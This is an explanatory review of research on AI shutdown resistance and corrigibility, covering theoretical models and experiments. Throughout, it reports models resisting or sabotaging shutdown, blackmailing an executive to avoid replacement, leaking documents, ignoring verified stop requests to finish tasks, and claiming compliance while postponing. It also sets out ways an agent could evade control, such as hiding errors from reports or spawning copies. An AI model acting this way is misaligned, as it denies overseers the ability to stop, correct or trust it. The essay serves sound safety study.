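In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it has stopped running. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a short version by co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, including self-preservation, because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. By this reasoning, the agent halfway through a database migration has a reason to resist an engineer who asks for control, because handing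 it over could keep the agent from finishing.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if staying on would help an agent reach its goal, it doesn't follow that the agent will try to stay on. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), applies this point to shutdown. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and some of them may count against self-preservation. The argument that an agent will resist shutdown therefore needs further premises about which goals the agent has and how it weighs them.

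Suppose finishing the migration is worth 10 to the agent, and keeping control raises its chance of finishing from 20 to 90 per cent, for an expected gain of 7. The agent lets go if it values complying with a stop request at 8, but keeps control if it values complying at 6. Omohundro and Bostrom give a reason to expect the gain from keeping control to be positive for most goals, but they don't estimate how much the agent values complying.

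Thorstad disputes the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which would require agents to seek power on an enormous scale. But an attempt to take back control can fail even when the agent seeks much less power. The agent that values compliance at 6 has no goals beyond one database, and the engineer still doesn't get control. Thorstad is also optimistic about language models' goals because the models grasp morality. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But an answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a model will do in the middle of a task.

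Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to estimate, without knowing an agent's goals, how likely it is to avoid shutdown. Their paper, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), considers an agent in a situation it never met in training. It can shut down or move to other states, some of which it can keep returning to. For any goal under which shutting down is best, swapping the values of the shutdown state and one of these recurring states gives another goal that fits the training equally well. Under the new goal, the agent stays on, provided it cares enough about the future. With nine recurring states, every goal that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't. If all goals that fit the training are equally likely, the chance that the agent shuts down is at most one in ten.

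Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake can still work out that they shouldn't steal one, because they have learned about theft in general. A model that won't steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either. This reply is strong when applied to language models, which would be of little use if they couldn't apply what they learned to new situations. It doesn't settle whether they have learned to stop when told to in the middle of a task, and Thorstad accepts that more training with shutdown requests could help.

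### The off-switch game

An agent can have a reason to keep control even if its only aim is to benefit the person who wants it back. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it does not know U exactly. It can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Neither survival nor finishing the job has any value of its own for the robot.

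Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

A faultless human would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot gains 3 by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

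Now suppose the human errs in either direction with probability e. The robot gets the benefit of a good action only if the human correctly allows it, and suffers the harm of a bad one if the human wrongly allows it:

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

The expected value of deferring falls below 4, the expected value of disabling the switch, once the human's error rate e exceeds 0.3. A robot that puts e above 0.3 therefore estimates that it serves the human better by disabling the switch. This threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers as long as it estimates that the human is less likely to be mistaken than it is.

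| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting without asking | Deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate above which the robot gains by holding on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A very confident agent expects to gain almost nothing from human control, and even a careful supervisor may make too many mistakes for the agent to yield control. If the agent's confidence is justified, it may be right not to yield in that case. This is difficult for the operator because an overconfident agent does the same calculation and reaches the same answer.

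In a takeover, the agent usually learns of the human's decision while it is already working, but the threshold stays the same. Suppose an agent is 70 per cent confident that its task is good when a person with an error rate of 10 per cent tells it to stop. The probability that the task is good and the person wrongly stops it is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the probability that the task is bad and the person rightly stops it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The agent's confidence that the task is good should therefore fall to 0.07 / 0.34, or about 21 per cent, and it should give up control. If the person's error rate were 30 per cent, the agent's confidence would fall to exactly 50 per cent, leaving it undecided.

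Whether the agent has reason to keep control also depends on the kind of mistake the person makes. A person who wrongly stops good actions but never allows bad ones gives the agent a reason to keep control once the error rate passes 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A person who only makes the opposite mistake, allowing some bad actions, never gives it such a reason, because even if they approve everything, the agent gets the same 4 as it would by not asking. Supervisors who stop agents too readily may therefore give them more incentive to resist than inattentive supervisors do.

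Real people are more likely to err when little is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model this. If the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how sharply the person's chance of approving an action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The product |μ| × Pr(C) is what the agent would lose if the person overruled it at random. The agent defers only if the person's judgement contains enough information to make up for this loss. The paper's example of a case where it doesn't is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

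SAE International's grounds for delay at Levels 4 and 5 also depend on comparing the person's likely mistakes with the machine's. An agent would make this comparison when the request arrives, using its own estimates of both error rates.

Evidence of poor human takeovers would raise the agent's estimate of e. The crew at Nagoya had a working disconnect button and still lost the aircraft, and an agent that has learned from many reports of such accidents may doubt that the next person will do better. But investigators write reports about takeovers that went wrong, so an estimate based on them will be too high. A good handback lowers the true error rate, because a person who knows the state of the task makes fewer mistakes. If the agent's estimate follows the true rate, better handbacks also weaken its reason to keep control.

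Another limit of the game is that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, gather the information itself and then decide. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the machine can each have private information, which affects the machine's incentive to avoid shutdown. If an agent has read ten thousand log lines that its supervisor hasn't, the supervisor's ignorance may contribute more to e than poor judgement does.

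*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), published a year before the game, describes a deeper problem with relying on uncertainty. An agent can be unsure how to achieve a badly framed goal and still be certain that the goal is right. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it will watch them to find out. But it will still resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

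### Thornley's theorem

In the off-switch game, the agent wants only to help. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers agents with almost any goals. In what he calls a shutdown-influencing state, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. In the basic version, these actions change only the probability that the button is pressed, and the agent gives up nothing to take them.

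The theorem has six conditions, which are roughly these:

- The agent's preference between two options does not change when other options become available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next.
- It does not mind having tampered with the button, although it may care whether somebody presses it.
- Shifting probability between two prospects that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
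- If it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting whichever outcome it prefers.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. If it doesn't interfere, the chance of a press is 50 per cent and its expected value is 7. If it interferes, it can cut that chance to 10 per cent, which raises its expected value to 9.4. These numbers are only an illustration, since the proof uses only the agent's rankings.

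An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but Thornley argues that useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from 0 to 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. For a given length of run, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent either prefers one run or values both equally in every pair, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. If it valued 3 facts in a short run exactly as much as 2 in a long one, it would have to prefer 3 in a long run to both, because it prefers 3 facts to 2 in a long run. In the other 30 or more pairs, the agent has a stake in when it shuts down.

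Tampering with a shutdown button usually takes time and effort, but Thornley argues that a useful agent may do it anyway, because being useful requires accepting a smaller result now for a larger one later. An agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding tomorrow's 101. More patient agents would give up more, so this kind of usefulness makes them harder to stop.

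Thornley doubts that developers can break the tampering condition, which looks the easiest to break, just by training agents to dislike tampering. An agent penalised for blocking the button may learn to avoid only that method. It could still persuade people not to press the button, build a decoy or set up copies of itself that ignore the button. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually attractive opportunity to tamper. Soares and colleagues similarly object to penalties for deception because the agent still has a reason to search for methods that the penalty doesn't cover.

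Thorstad replies that Thornley leaves out the request to stop. His dog wants to eat whatever it has found on the pavement, yet drops it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to stay on, but prefer to stop if someone asks. In Thorstad's version of the problem, a person can ask the agent to stop before it chooses what to do about the button. The request is evidence that continuing could be harmful, as in the calculation with the 10 per cent error rate. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also prefer honouring a request to ignoring it. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if agents are badly confused about what people want or largely indifferent to it.

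Both descriptions apply to takeovers, at different times. Thorstad's is better once an engineer has asked for control. Before then, the agent may be able to affect whether anyone asks, for example by leaving an alarming error out of its progress report. A disposition to obey requests doesn't prevent this kind of evasion, because there is no request to obey. Thornley's original theorem fits this case well.

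### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, including attempts to switch it off. They set five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. It must shut down when someone presses the button, and it must not try to prevent or cause a press. Any agents it builds must obey the button too. Otherwise, it should pursue the goal its programmers gave it.

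Giving the agent a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses the off button can give it a reason to prevent the press or to cause it. If normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, the agent gains by preventing the press. If shutting down is worth 20, it gains by causing one, perhaps by misbehaving until somebody reacts. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case from earlier work, an agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except in the shut-down state. This agent shuts down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but not very useful.

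Utility indifference, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward continually so that the two branches stay equal. For each action, the designers add to the value of shutting down

f = (expected value of working, if nobody presses) − (expected value of shutting down, if somebody presses)

If working is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 2, the agent gets an extra 8 when someone presses its shutdown button. If the value of working rises to 50, the extra rises to 48. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will shut down after a press and won't accept even a tiny loss in its work merely to change the probability of a press.

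The same proof shows why the technique fails. Since the agent is compensated in full for a press, it has no reason to keep its ability to stop. Suppose it starts several helper programs, and making them obey the stop order would take an extra second. The agent won't take that second, however much damage the helpers could do after a shutdown. The engineer would then take over a task that the helpers were still working on.

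The agent also chooses its actions as if nobody will ever press the button, which can produce strange behaviour. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, its expected value is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values the plan at 10. The philosopher Lewis, whom Soares and colleagues cite here, called this managing the news. In a workplace, such an agent might arrange for people to take over whenever a job was going badly, leaving them with the hardest moments.

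Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the news problem. They are less hopeful about solving the problem with the helpers, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent also causes the neglect. They add that nobody has a good definition of shutting down for an agent that is in the middle of building something. Stopping heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, and dismantling the work could take days. A release rule that has to name a safe state has the same problem.

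### Safe interruptibility

Training can also teach an agent to avoid interruptions, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose an agent can work on server A, where a finished job earns 10, or on server B, where a job earns 7. Engineers interrupt half its jobs on A, and an interrupted job earns nothing. An agent that learns from its average results will value A at 5 and B at 7, so it will move to B, where it avoids the interruptions.

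In *Safely interruptible agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong look for learning methods that avoid this. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily forcing the agent to behave differently. They then show that certain off-policy methods still learn the best behaviour for the agent's task, as though nobody had interfered. Off-policy methods estimate how good the best course of action would be even when the agent did something else. An agent using such a method would still value server A at 10. The result also requires limits on how often people interrupt.

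This guarantee lets operators practise takeovers during training without teaching the agent to avoid them. But it covers only what the agent learns from interruptions, not what it can work out by thinking ahead. An agent that understands that a stop order would end its task could still have Omohundro's reason to prevent one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this research complementary to their own, which uses a game to study whether the best behaviour lets a person switch the agent off.

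### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Someone who can't choose between a job in Leeds and one in Lisbon will often still be unable to choose if the Leeds job pays £50 more. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap. If the person were instead indifferent, valuing the two jobs exactly equally, the extra £50 would make them choose Leeds.

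In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the full course of events up to shutdown. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when both runs are short or both are long. It would have a gap between any short run and any long one, so it could lack a preference in all 36 pairs instead of at most 6.

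Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards shutdownable agents* that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives anything up to shift probability between longer and shorter runs. Resisting shutdown usually takes some effort, so the agent shouldn't resist. Thorstad describes their experiments in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares, collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The researchers rewarded agents for choosing evenly among the possible lengths and for collecting as many coins as they could within each. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both.

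The protection depends on the agent losing something when it resists. Otherwise, an agent without a preference might keep control by chance, so operators would need to make sure that resisting always leads to a loss. A gridworld also offers few ways to resist, so results from one are weak evidence of how an agent with a company's passwords would behave.

Many takeovers don't end the agent's run, which raises a further difficulty. Suppose an engineer takes over the migration and leaves the agent running to answer questions. The run can be equally long whether the agent keeps the migration or gives it up, so Thornley's proposal lets the agent prefer either. To benefit from the proposal, an operator would have to end the run at each takeover and start a new one for any remaining work. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explores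 a version that brings back the off-switch game's option to defer to a person.

### What the remedies cost

Thorstad argues that proposals like Thornley's carry a high safety tax: they make agents safer by making them perform worse. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent chooses the short game half the time and misses what it could have collected in the long one. The loss has no upper limit. If the long game offered 100 coins and the short game 1, a neutral agent would average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would collect 100.

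Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not count this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best result possible for the run length it got. The neutral agent in the example would get a perfect score. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. One can also defend the neutral agent by arguing that the operator should decide how long a run lasts. If another three steps would bring in 99 more coins, the operator can order those steps. This works when somebody is available to decide, and it takes some of the attention that automation was supposed to save.

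In the off-switch game, designers can make an agent defer more by making it less sure of what people want, but the agent becomes less useful if it is more uncertain than it should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that usefulness fell faster when the agent had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for designers of agents with many tools.

Whether a remedy is worth using depends on how often the agent would otherwise resist. Suppose each task is worth 100, a remedy reduces that by 5, someone asks for control in 1 task out of 100, and a failed takeover causes a loss of 10,000. If the agent would resist a share q of requests, the expected loss from resistance is 0.01 × q × 10,000 = 100q per task. A remedy that works perfectly is worth using once q exceeds 5 per cent. If a failed takeover caused a loss of 1,000,000, the threshold would be 0.05 per cent. The theorems don't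 give a value for q, so operators have to estimate it from how agents behave when someone tells them to stop.

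## Making the request: what shutdown experiments show

To estimate how often models resist shutdown, researchers tell them to stop in the middle of a task. The rate of resistance varies greatly with the wording of the request. The same model may carry on after one message and stop after another that differs by a sentence.

### A shutdown notice halfway through a task

Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI agents, ran the best-known of these experiments. As Thorstad describes it, they asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems. Each model ran a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, it received a message that the next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown mechanism and went on to answer later problems.

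When the instructions did not mention allowing a shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models in the user's message to allow it, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they specified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

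The position of the instruction also matters. A developer can put it in the user's message or in the system prompt, a standing text that the model receives first and that normally outranks anything the user types. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) notes that most models in the experiment were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. He also reports that some models resisted in up to 97 per cent of runs despite an explicit instruction. Thorstad's highest figure with an instruction is 72 per cent, and the difference in position may explain the gap. A company therefore can't assume that its agent will follow a rule more reliably because the rule is in the system prompt, although a developer would expect it to.

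Thorstad thinks the experiment provides little evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. The models were doing nothing harmful, the study covers a single task, and once the models were explicitly told to allow shutdown, most of the resistance came from one model out of thirteen. These are good reasons to avoid a broad conclusion, but they are less reassuring about ordinary situations where a person needs to take control back. An engineer may need control of a harmless task too, and someone who sets an agent to work may not think to add an instruction about shutdown.

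### Unclear instructions, a drive to finish, or self-preservation

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar task to find the cause. The team measured compliance more strictly than Palisade did, counting anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs when it had no instruction about shutdown, and in 84 per cent when the team told it in advance to allow a shutdown.

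The team then ranked the shutdown above all other instructions and explained that complying meant continuing to request problems. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in every run when the team told it that the machine would be wiped and that a newer model would replace it. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, complied in every run too.

Spelling out how to comply helped because Gemini had sometimes requested nothing, apparently believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Those runs counted as failures, although the model was trying to obey. In 89 per cent of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The DeepMind team concluded that unclear priorities explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did, though it did not rule out a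 mild preference for staying on.

Palisade Research replied that it had never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive, and that it too thought the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to finish the task. But in its own runs, some models still resisted after being told that the shutdown took precedence. Palisade also argued that researchers can find a wording that removes almost any single behaviour, and that this does not explain why the behaviour occurs or when it will return.

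The two groups therefore disagree less than the headlines about their work suggested, and mainly over how much resistance remains once the instructions are clear. Grok 4 is the hardest case for DeepMind's explanation, because it resisted in 67 per cent of runs even after being told that the shutdown should interrupt the task. DeepMind's team did not test its own wording on Grok 4, so nobody knows whether clearer instructions would have stopped it resisting.

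A further test by the DeepMind team is evidence against self-preservation as the main cause. When the shutdown request came after the models had submitted their answers, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. A model that valued staying on for its own sake would have had the same reason to resist after finishing the task. The result fits both of the other explanations, because a model that has finished its task has no conflict to misread and nothing left to complete. Omohundro's argument about shutdown also requires only a drive to finish the task.

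The remedy depends on why a model resists shutdown. If its instructions are unclear, operators can write clearer ones. If it has a drive to finish its task, the instructions also have to rank the stop order above the task, and operators may have to repeat that ranking for each new kind of conflict. If a model valued its own survival, better wording would probably help much less.

When someone needs control immediately, a misread request can be as bad as a refused one. The earlier time budget allowed 3 seconds for the agent to release control. If the agent mistakes the first message for part of a puzzle, and the engineer takes 5 seconds to notice and send a clearer one, the takeover is already 2 seconds over budget. In those 5 seconds, an agent that makes 2 tool calls a second makes 10 more. The engineer can't wait to find out whether the agent misunderstood or resisted, though the difference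 will matter to whoever trains the next model.

### When the pressure falls on a person

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, put a person between the model and its task, where Palisade's experiment had used a script. The researchers gave 16 models the role of an email agent at a fictional company. The messages each model handled showed that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it, and that he was having an affair.

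The researchers varied two conditions. In some runs, they gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. In some, the company planned to replace the model. When both conditions were present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some models made the threat much less often, including GPT-4o at 15 per cent. When neither condition was present, no model used blackmail.

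The models responded differently when the researchers removed the conflicting goal and left only the replacement:

| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 needed a goal to defend, while for Claude Opus 4 the prospect of replacement was nearly enough. This is better evidence for self-preservation than anything in Palisade's experiment, but Anthropic doubted that self-preservation was the only cause. Some models reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others doubted the claim in the emails that the replacement would have the same priorities. Self-preservation can't explain the results of a related experiment, in which the models were safe from shutdown but had a goal that conflicted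 with the company's. All 16 leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival at least occasionally.

These percentages are poor estimates of how often an agent would blackmail people in practice. The researchers repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave, and they made honest alternatives look hopeless. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. But the models may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test.

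Adding rules to the system prompt, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it. These rules forbade particular methods. Nobody told the email agent that the company's decision to replace it outranked its goal, whereas the wording that worked on Grok 4 ranked the shutdown above the task.

In the scenario, the agent learned of the plan by reading the mail and acted before anyone asked it to give up control, which is the period that Thornley's theorem describes. A better-worded request would not have helped. A company can reduce this risk by keeping its plans to take back control out of data the agent reads, and by preventing the agent from contacting the person who will carry them out. It also helps if a second person can order the stop, because pressuring one executive then achieves little.

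### Later tests of the cause

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, considers three explanations for Claude's earlier blackmail. Anthropic's training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, another part of the training might have had a bad side effect, or the training might have left a gap. The researchers now think the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of the relevant training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. When it had access to an inbox and faced a dilemma, it relied on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, which includes a lot of science fiction about machines that turn on their owners.

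Kutasov and colleagues tested this by further training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In another test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Both results support the idea that the model was partly acting out the kind of character it expected to find in such a story.

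If so, a stop request that reads like a scene from a thriller could prompt the kind of behaviour found in thrillers. This is speculative, but it gives operators another reason to write such requests in dull, routine language.

The researchers also compared ways of training the assistant out of this behaviour. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation only reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant also explained its values in the examples, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the assistant only advised people facing their own ethical dilemmas.

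According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic trained the model directly on similar scenarios. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 the same way. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The zeros are better evidence for the later models, which had no such training, though their training data may include accounts of the scenario, which Anthropic has published.

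A developer's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, can also be hard to apply when an operator takes over from a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes overall that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". It compares Opus 5 with Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. An operator needs to know, more narrowly, how often a model stops when somebody interrupts its work.

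### Newer models and signed requests

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured this for seven newer models, including Fable 5. They cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and recorded how the model responded. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (faults to repair in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). With 50 tasks from each source, six wordings of the request and ten interruption points, the seven models produced 63,000 responses.

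The researchers also addressed a problem the earlier experiments had left open, which is how an agent can tell whether a request to stop really comes from its operator. An agent should doubt such a request because it reads a lot of text that its operator did not write, and attackers can hide instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection. In the main experiment, standing instructions identified the trusted operator, and the model could ask the harness to check the request's signature. It could also stop, postpone or refuse.

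Across all seven models, the share of responses that failed to stop was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. These rates are far lower than the 88 to 95 per cent in Palisade's experiment, but the tasks, instructions and scoring differ, so the difference in rates does not show how much the models have improved.

Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues had sent the same six requests as plain text. They had also hidden a stop request in files and database results that the agent read during its work, where the right response was to ignore it. The results for Terminal-Bench show how much depends on whether an agent can check who is asking:

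| Model | Failed to stop for a signed request | Failed to stop for an unsigned request | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

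Without signatures, models that avoided one failure mostly made the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped when it should have, but it also stopped for most of the planted requests, so anyone who could add a line to a spreadsheet might halt its work. Fable 5 ignored almost all the planted requests, but also 23 per cent of the genuine ones. With signatures, it stopped every time, so it seems to have ignored the genuine requests more out of caution about the sender than unwillingness to stop. An engineer with no way to sign a request would still have the same difficulty stopping it, whatever the reason.

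The signature may not account for all of the improvement. The same change also named a trusted operator and added to each request a reminder that the model could check it. An operator who adds only a signature might therefore see less improvement than one who adopts the whole system.

The results can also be compared with the earlier calculation that a remedy is worthwhile above a resistance rate of 5 per cent, or 0.05 per cent if a failed takeover is a hundred times as bad. Qwen's 11.7 per cent exceeds both thresholds, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.3 per cent exceeds only the lower one. This comparison assumes that a takeover fails whenever the model doesn't stop, but it can still succeed if the harness can block the agent's tools.

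### How the reason and the timing change the response

The six wordings differed mainly in the reason they gave for stopping. On SWE-chat, a bare order to stop failed in 2.7 per cent of cases, and one that cited an emergency in the company's live systems failed in 2.4 per cent. A halt requested by a human overseer failed in 0.4 per cent. Individual models varied more. Qwen failed to stop after 18.2 per cent of the bare orders, and Kimi after 7.4 per cent of the emergency ones.

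In all three sets of recordings, the message with the lowest failure rate was a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. The other five messages ordered the agent to stop. The notice may have worked better because it instead removed the reason to continue, but the experiment can't confirm this because the messages differ in several other ways.

By contrast, a warning that the agent had used 95 per cent of its token budget (the amount of text it can read and write) sometimes made it hurry to finish, even though the message also ordered it to stop immediately. Kimi responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This request failed more often than any other unsigned request, in 20.6 per cent of cases on SWE-bench and 31.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench. An operator who gives a shortage as the reason for stopping may therefore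 cause the agent to rush to do more work first.

The effect of timing was less consistent. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3 per cent at the start of the recordings to 1.2 per cent at the end, and for DeepSeek it rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. More of the later responses claimed that the task was nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, mainly because it called the request suspicious less often as the work went on. On SWE-chat, the overall rate hardly changed. An engineer can't count on there being a good moment to ask, and will usually have to ask when control is needed.

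Some agents that don't resist stopping still fail to adjust because they handle interruptions badly. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models that do well when left alone may do worse when someone cuts their reasoning short or changes the task halfway, and concluded that handling interruptions is a separate ability. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduced a test of this ability for web-browsing agents in which the user adds to, revises or withdraws part of a request. A takeover often requires the same ability, since an engineer may want the agent to drop one part of a job and keep another running.

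### What a model says and what it does

An agent's reply does not reliably show whether it has stopped. In 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat responses where the agent failed to stop, it agreed to the request, asked for no delay and mentioned no unfinished work, yet selected the option to postpone. These may be mistakes in using the controls, but a person who read only the text would believe that the agent had yielded, when the harness had not received an order to stop.

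Agents more often carried on without mentioning the request than refused or postponed it. Among the 502 failures with unsigned requests, 385 involved no stop, refusal or postponement. Even when requests were signed, agents simply issued further task commands in most of the failures on the two benchmarks. A monitor that looked only for refusals would miss these cases, so monitors have to watch the agent's tool calls.

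The reasons that models gave are also weaker evidence than they appear. Biyani and colleagues had another model sort the responses by stated reason. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious, at 38.6 per cent, though most of those responses came from Qwen and few used the signature check. On SWE-chat, the most common reason was that the task came first, at 25.8 per cent. On SWE-bench, about half of the responses gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues caution that these labels do not establish why a model behaved as it did.

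Still, some responses are hard to explain by doubt about the sender. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the harness had confirmed the signature. In one case, Kimi checked a request, received confirmation that it was genuine and postponed anyway, because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". This supports Palisade's view that a drive to finish a task can persist despite a clear and legitimate order.

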